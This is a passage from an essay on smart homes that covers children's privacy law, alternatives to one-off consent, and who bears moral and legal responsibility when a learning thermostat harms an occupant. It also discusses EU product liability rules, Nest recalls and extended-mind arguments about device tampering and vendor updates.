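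The United States has no general federal privacy law, so its rules on children matter more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) updated its children's online privacy rule, known as COPPA, in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. The rule now explicitly covers biometric identifiers such as voiceprints and facial templates, and it requires separate parental consent for many disclosures to third parties. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to delete them when parents asked. The FTC has allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf when a company uses the data only for education. But it won a $6 million penalty against the education company Edmodo, which had used children's data for advertising and left schools to obtain parents' consent.

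### What could replace a single act of consent

If a single click of consent can't cover everything a home will later do, occupants need other protection. When a light shows that a microphone is active, guests can at least notice it and ask about it. A physical cover on a camera gives more assurance, because anyone can see that the camera can't film them, whereas they have to trust the software that controls a light. One of the interview studies in *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy*, with 19 people, proposed "tangible privacy" for this reason. However, signals make a home less ambient, and people stop noticing a light that is always on.

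Guest modes often do less for visitors than the name suggests. Two of the 49 apps that He and colleagues examined had a guest or experience mode, but it only let someone try the app without an account and did nothing for visitors to the home. A useful guest mode would stop the home from learning during a visit, then delete the recordings and restore the ordinary settings when the visit ends. It would have kept one Nest owner's thermostat from learning a cold schedule while his pregnant daughter was visiting. A switch by the front door would work better than automatic detection, because a home that detects guests has to identify them first. A babysitter should be able to use the switch without the owner's password.

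Processing data inside the home keeps the data from the vendor and from anyone who breaks into its servers. It doesn't protect people from an abusive partner who controls the device, or a teenager from a parent who checks their movements every evening. In a classroom, it would allow a system to adjust the light without sending video anywhere. Cameras would still film the pupils, though, so local processing can reduce the harm of sensing without making it voluntary. It works best when recordings are also deleted quickly, which leaves less time for anyone to misuse them.

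A school could also let parents vote on the system instead of collecting a signature from each family. A vote can't make a child's consent free, but it can force the school to explain what the system is for and what it has achieved elsewhere. Under the GDPR, a state school will often have to rely on its public task rather than consent as its legal basis, and show that the sensing is necessary for that task. Pupils should have a say too, because they know what it is like to sit under the cameras. A sensible decision would approve the system for one term, state what result would justify continuing, and keep an equally good place for pupils who refuse. An outside body should check the result, since the school may not want to admit that it wasted the money.

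Households can do something similar on a smaller scale by giving every adult access to the settings and discussing them again when somebody moves in. Unlike most forms of consent, this would give Utto's daughter a chance to object to the filter before her friends give up on her. This depends on people being able to disagree safely at home. Where they can't, the stronger person can control the shared account too. Vendors need to let people remove a former partner's access with help from a support organisation, without having to prove ownership of the thermostat.

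## Who is responsible when the environment does harm?

It is easy to say who is to blame when a former partner turns off someone's heating from another city, but harder when a home lowers the heating by itself because of a pattern it has learned, and everyone involved meant well.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and known what they were doing and what might result. Many familiar excuses deny one of these conditions. Telakivi and colleagues' examples include coercion, which takes away control, and mistake, which is a failure of knowledge. But ignorance doesn't always excuse. A driver who never has the brakes checked can't plead that they didn't know the brakes were worn.

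A home that learns weakens both conditions for nearly everyone connected with it. The user does not decide to lower the heating and may not notice that it has happened. The vendor wrote the software but did not set the heating schedule, which depends on how one household behaved last autumn.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine is responsible for its faults, and the operator is responsible for how they use it. This arrangement no longer works when a machine keeps changing its own rules, because neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias thought society had to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody has enough control over some of their actions to be responsible for them.

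This argument is convincing about single events but less so about risks. Suppose a vendor has heating controllers in two million homes, and each winter one home in 100,000 gets dangerously cold with somebody inside. The vendor can't say which homes these will be, but it can expect about 20 each winter. That knowledge matters for blame, and the vendor can act on it. Each user sees only one home, where nothing has gone wrong so far.

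### A cold Tuesday

In the autumn, Utto works at a library on Tuesdays and Thursdays. His home learns that the house is empty on those days and lets the temperature fall as low as 12°C until he is due back. In January his mother, who is 84 and frail, moves into the spare room. On a freezing Tuesday she sits reading in an armchair, and the only motion sensor, which is in the hall, detects nobody. She feels cold and goes to look at the thermostat, still out of the sensor's view, but she leaves it alone because Utto once told her that it learns from every adjustment and she doesn't want to spoil it. By three o'clock her room is at 14°C. The World Health Organization recommends at least 18°C in cold seasons and says vulnerable people may need more. When Utto comes home she is confused, and she spends a week in hospital with hypothermia.

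The table adds the other facts of this invented case.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Utto | His mother was at home and felt the cold. He didn't know that the home had learned to expect an empty house. | He could have set a higher minimum temperature or told the app that someone was always in. |
| Installer | The manual recommended a sensor in every room that people use by day, and the house had one in the hall. | They could have fitted more sensors or warned Utto, but could do nothing after leaving. |
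| Vendor | Other customers had complained that the system mistook people sitting still for an empty house. It knew nothing about Utto's mother. | It could have raised the default minimum in every home overnight. |
| Cloud provider | Its servers were down from noon until four, which delayed the vendor's low-temperature alert to Utto. It knew nothing about any household. | It could have restored the service sooner, but had no control over the heating software. |

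On these facts the vendor deserves most of the blame, since it knew about the weakness and could have corrected it. Its part is clearer if the controller weighs costs as Mozer's house did. Suppose lowering the heating for the day saves €2, the vendor prices an occupant's discomfort at €10, and the system estimates a 4% chance that someone is home. The expected cost of discomfort is 0.04 × €10 = €0.40, which is less than the €2 saved, so the system lowers the heating. If the vendor also included a 1% chance that a cold day injures a frail occupant, and priced that injury at €50,000, lowering the heating while someone is home would cost €10 + 0.01 × €50,000 = €510. The expected cost would then be 0.04 × €510 = €20.40, so the system would leave the heating on.

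The system could have protected Utto's mother with the same 4% estimate if it had weighed mistakes differently. It learned the estimate, but a person at the company chose how much weight to give a mistake, or chose not to think about it. Much of the apparent responsibility gap in this case disappears once we identify who set that weight.

Utto bears some blame too, because he had the one fact nobody else had. Checking the settings when his mother moved in would have taken him only a few minutes, though few people would think to do it. The installer was also at fault, but only slightly. The outage helped cause the harm, but it would be odd to blame the cloud provider unless it had promised the vendor a service fit for safety warnings. The vendor chose to send such a warning through a single remote server. As for Utto's mother, she followed her son's advice, and hypothermia makes people confused.

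Small changes to the story would shift the blame. If Utto had dismissed three prompts about whether anyone new lived in the house, he would bear more of it. If nobody had ever complained and the vendor had tested its sensors on people sitting still, the vendor might have done nothing wrong. The second version comes closest to the gap Matthias described, since a serious harm would remain with hardly anyone to blame.

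### Tracing, sharing and paying

One way to close the gap is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but they chose to drink. Utto likewise chose to install the system, but his mother was then healthy and living elsewhere, so he could hardly have foreseen what happened. Tracing his responsibility to the day she moved in is more reasonable. Tracing also tends to lead back to the user, who usually understands the system least.

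Another reply is that several parties can share responsibility. Moral responsibility isn't a fixed sum, so the vendor's greater carelessness doesn't make Utto less responsible. This fits the case well, but in practice four parties who each did a little wrong can each blame the other three, while Utto's mother has to find out which of them did what.

The vendor could instead be liable whether or not it was at fault. It profits from the product, can see problems across many homes, and can spread the cost. Twenty injuries a winter at €50,000 each come to €1 million, or 50 cents for each of the two million homes. Such a rule would compensate Utto's mother without a long argument about who should have known what. It wouldn't give her an explanation or an apology, which she may want more than the money. Paying for a harm is different from being to blame for it, so liability without fault fills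 the legal gap better than the moral one.

### Liability law in December 2026

European law already takes the no-fault approach to defective products and will soon apply it more clearly to software. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so it would normally apply to a claim about a thermostat that Utto bought last summer. According to one of the new directive's recitals, however, an update or continuous learning can modify a product so substantially that it counts as newly placed on the market.

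Under the new directive, software is a product. A digital service counts as a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. Remote heating control would presumably also qualify.

Utto's mother would have to prove that the system was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale and the needs of its intended users. A vendor that advertises to the families of older people would therefore struggle to defend a 12°C minimum.

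Several other rules would help her:

- She needs no contract with the vendor, and the vendor can't exclude its liability in its terms of use.
- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely, though the company can rebut the presumption.
- A manufacturer can usually escape liability if the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't do so if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
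- Utto's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the vendor owes her.

The directive is much less useful for other harms a home might cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely economic loss or breaches of privacy on their own. If Utto loses a client because his home held back an email, he will have to rely on his contract with the vendor or on national law.

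In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against the installer, or against Utto himself, therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

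Real home devices have failed in similar ways. In January 2016, *The New York Times* reported that a software bug had drained the batteries of Nest thermostats, leaving some households without heating in midwinter. Nest traced the problem to an update it had sent in December. According to the article, Nest's terms required customers to take disputes to arbitration instead of suing.

In 2014 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 440,000 Nest Protect smoke alarms, although nobody had reported an injury. People could silence the alarm by waving at it, and Nest had found that movement near the device during a real fire might also silence it. The company disabled the feature remotely in alarms connected to the internet. The device could misread what people were doing, as Utto's heating did, and the vendor could change it in hundreds of thousands of homes without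 visiting any of them. A company that keeps this much control over its products after selling them has little basis for saying they are out of its hands.

### If the home's mistakes are the user's own

The discussion so far has treated the home as separate from Utto. Clowes and colleagues use the example of Janet, a recruitment consultant, to show what might change if the home were part of him. Janet relies on an AI system to assess job candidates, and it turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. If the system is only a tool, people focus on the developer, who gave her opaque software. If it is part of Janet's mind, the decisions came from her own thinking, and people normally hold each other responsible for their decisions.

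The same reasoning applies to credit. Clowes and colleagues also describe Anna, an architect who works out her designs with drafting software. Nobody would credit the makers of the software with her buildings, since she controls and coordinates the work.

Even if Utto's mind extended into the home, his and Janet's responsibility for the cold Tuesday would still depend on what they could have known and controlled. The home's error would then be something like Utto forgetting that his mother was in, which seems to put him more at fault than having bought a faulty thermostat. But a man who forgets an appointment because of a brain injury has an excuse, even though the injury is inside him.

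Treating the system as a tool doesn't clear the user either. If Janet had noticed that no women were getting through, she would be to blame for carrying on, whether or not the system was part of her mind. Treating the system as part of the user's mind changes whom we suspect first. The vendor might welcome that change, because it could use the claim that "your home is part of you" both to sell the system and to deflect blame.

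### When tampering becomes assault

The thesis could also give users legal protection. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), argue that deliberately damaging some devices should count as personal assault. They start from a British legal precedent that bodily injury includes injury to the parts of the victim's body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". If intentionally harming such parts is assault, and a well-integrated device can be one of them, then intentionally harming the device is plausibly assault too.

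Not every device would qualify, because Carter and Palermos require a person and a device to influence each other continuously through feedback loops. A shopping list or a phone number stored on a SIM card fails because the influence runs only one way. In their example, a hacker ruins two people's laptops with the same malicious program. One laptop is brand new, while the owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings around the way he works. On their view, only the second owner is the victim of an assault.

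The example also raises a difficulty, because the hacker did the same thing to both people and could not have known whose laptop was part of its owner. The law accepts some luck of this kind, as when the same punch bruises one person and kills another. But someone who throws a punch means to hit a person, whereas the hacker may have meant only to break computers.

Their other main case is more persuasive. Neil Harbisson, an artist born without colour vision, has a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask readers to suppose that this had scrambled the colours he hears without hurting the rest of his body. Calling that property damage would miss what had happened to him. But pulling at something fixed to a person's skull is already force against their body, so we can't learn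 much from this case about a remote server.

One objection is that people can replace a laptop but not a brain. Carter and Palermos reply that once bionic limbs work as well as natural ones, the same reasoning would treat a serious attack on someone's limb as mere property damage. They accept that today's hardware is easy to replace when its owner has a backup, but say this only moves the problem to the online accounts that hold the backup. They also expect future devices to adapt physically to their users, who might then need "technotherapy", as long and distressing as physiotherapy, to get used to a replacement. They conclude only that the idea of extended assault deserves serious consideration.

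Utto's home might meet their condition in part, for example through lighting that follows his heartbeat. A faulty update would still not be an assault, because the vendor didn't intend any harm. If a hacker lowered the heating out of malice, the argument might make Utto a victim of assault through damage to his system. It would give no further protection to his mother, who is the one in hospital, because ordinary law already forbids deliberately injuring her, regardless of whose mind the heating belonged to.

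### Can users have the protection without the burden?

Utto would benefit from treating his home as part of him when someone attacks it and as a separate product when it hurts his mother. The body provides a partial precedent for this seemingly unfair position, since something can be protected as part of a person without that person being to blame for everything it does. Breaking someone's arm is assault, but nobody blames that person if the arm knocks over a child during an unexpected seizure.

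The precedent has limits, since someone who knows they have seizures and drives anyway is responsible for the resulting crash. People have to take reasonable care over parts of themselves that may harm others, and Utto would have to take at least that much care over his home. He would also have to take responsibility for its ordinary mistakes, as people do for their careless judgments. He can't consistently claim the filter as his own attention when a hacker alters it and disown it when it screens out his sister in the way he has long accepted.

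When a device counts as part of an agent, protection and blame seem to come together for each function, though neither is unlimited. Telakivi and colleagues suggest that a device is part of an agent only while it supports that agent's capacities. On a plausible reading, this condition would not separate the two, because it would reduce both the protection of a harmful system and the blame attached to it. If Utto's home had begun to undermine his choices, it would no longer be part of him as an agent, so a hacker who attacked it would not be attacking him.

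### Who may change a part of someone's mind?

Vendors can also change how a user thinks when they update a system, usually with good intentions. Clowes and colleagues quote Vold and Hernández-Orallo, who argue that manufacturers should obtain informed consent before they update or discontinue such a system. They say that on a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, modifying the system "should be compared to modifying the brain".

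Changing a system can do harm even if it keeps all its functions. Clowes and colleagues imagine someone who spends weeks mastering a complicated app before an update moves everything around. The person performs worse for a while, although the app can do as much as before. Anna might even lose confidence in her own abilities if her drafting software changed radically.

Their hardest case is an app for people with Alzheimer's disease. The people who test a prototype come to rely on it, but the company then redesigns the app to help millions and can no longer afford to maintain the old version. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might accept the loss to a few for the benefit of many. Someone who starts from individual rights might forbid the company to withdraw something these people's thinking depends on. The company could have avoided part of this conflict by setting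 money aside before the trial to keep the prototype running for the people who needed it. Makers of medical implants have a similar duty to the patients in their trials.

Companies already withdraw systems that people rely on. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many of them protested, and other people often treated the protests as evidence of unhealthy dependence. Whether or not the model was part of anyone's mind, its users lost something that mattered to them and had no say in the decision.

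Nest bought Revolv, which made a hub for controlling other household devices, and then shut down the service that the hubs needed to work. In 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether disabling the hubs was unfair to their buyers. It closed the case without taking action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was offering full refunds. A refund is a reasonable remedy for losing a hub that switches on lamps, but it would be a poor one for losing a system that had spent ten years learning the daily routine of someone with dementia.

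The think tank Autonomy argues that if a phone is part of its user's mind, someone with a two-year contract is renting part of their mind, and advertisers can buy space in it. Autonomy proposes cooperative or public ownership of such technologies, and AI that runs locally under the user's control. Public ownership would remove the profit motive, but it could give a government the access that a company has now. Local control seems safer for a home. Someone like Utto typically owns the thermostat on his wall but has only a licence for its learning software, so a right to keep using the last working version would help him more than a change in who owns the software.

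### Does it matter morally where the mind ends?

These arguments assume that being part of a mind gives a thing special moral importance. Neil Levy defended a version of this assumption in his 2007 book *Neuroethics*. Under his strong principle of ethical parity, altering the things people think with is morally equivalent to altering their brains, other things being equal, because minds extend into the environment. Under his weak principle, the two are equivalent only to the extent that the reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy concludes that changing a brain isn't especially problematic just because the change is internal.

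Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, points out that the strong principle needs a hidden premise. Even if a notebook is part of Otto's mind, it deserves the same protection as his brain only if everything that contributes to a mind has equal moral value. That premise is doubtful, because hair and fingers are both parts of a person, but cutting off a finger is much worse than cutting hair. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong principle and substantially modifies the weak one.

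Heinrichs relies heavily on the fact that people can replace external tools. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), agrees with much of Heinrichs's argument but doubts that replaceability can support so much of it. Replaceability seems to affect how bad a loss is without showing what kind of loss it is. Utto loses an afternoon if the vendor has a backup of everything his home has learned, but he may lose years of adjustment if it doesn't, whether or not the records were part of his mind.

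Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object to parity on other grounds. They argue that interventions that act directly on the brain bypass a person's psychological capacities, which leaves the person with less control over the result. In a talk defending parity, Levy holds that the effect on the person matters and the means don't. The case of Utto's home suggests that each side is partly right. Utto can consider and reject a message telling him to rest, but he can't do that with light that pulses to synchronise his brain activity. Both come from outside his head, so their location doesn't explain why the light is more worrying. But they differ partly in their means, which Levy says don't matter.

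Others use moral arguments to decide where minds end. According to *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (Cassinadri and Fasoli, 2023), Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza see no other way to settle the dispute between the extended and embedded views, so they propose choosing the view with the better moral consequences. Caroline King makes a related argument about Dana, a student with a learning disability who plans her work with a graphic organiser. King argues that the embedded view gives Dana too little credit because it attributes part of the work to the tool, whereas the extended view counts the work as hers.

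Cassinadri and Fasoli reply that the embedded view demeans Dana only if one already thinks less of people who need support. They call that assumption ableist. Without it, Dana can be a skilled user of an external tool and lose no standing. In their view, the moral difference comes from assumptions that people add to the two theories. Farina and Lavazza maintain their position.

The cold Tuesday gives another reason to distrust the method. If a hacker attacks Utto's home, the extended view seems morally preferable because it treats the attack on him as more serious. If the home harms his mother, the embedded view seems preferable because it keeps attention on the vendor. But the home is the same in both cases, so we can't learn what Utto's mind consists of from a method that counts the home as part of it for one complaint and not for the other.

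Chatterjee, in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, argues that the law should treat unlawful interference with mind-extending objects as something like battery or false imprisonment, not merely as a property violation. Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, disagrees. He argues that "extended assault" may be only a new name that follows from accepting extended cognition. If it is meant to be more than that, he argues, it wrongly assumes that the moral right against assault always protects people more strongly than the right against property damage, when burning down someone's house is usually worse than shoving them.

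The law can also give an object special protection without deciding whether it is part of anyone's mind. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, because phones hold so much private information. Clowes and colleagues hold that many ethical concerns are the same under the embedded and extended views, but they think the choice between them affects emphasis. The embedded view, they argue, may lead people to underrate what someone loses when they lose a device, while the extended view may lead people to treat ordinary claims about property as claims about persons.

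White and colleagues would draw the boundary case by case. They quote Kirsh's prediction that as people join up with more machines, "Law is the arbiter, but scientists will be the expert witness". A court hearing the mother's claim would draw the boundary around the heating system and its updates, because it has to judge a product. A court trying a hacker might draw it around Utto and his filter. This is workable, but people need to know before they act what the law will count as an assault, and vendors need to know before they release an update whether it requires consent. Legislators could give them more certainty by basing the rules on facts that people can check in advance, such as whether a vendor sells a system to people who can't manage without it and how long a replacement would take to learn the same things.
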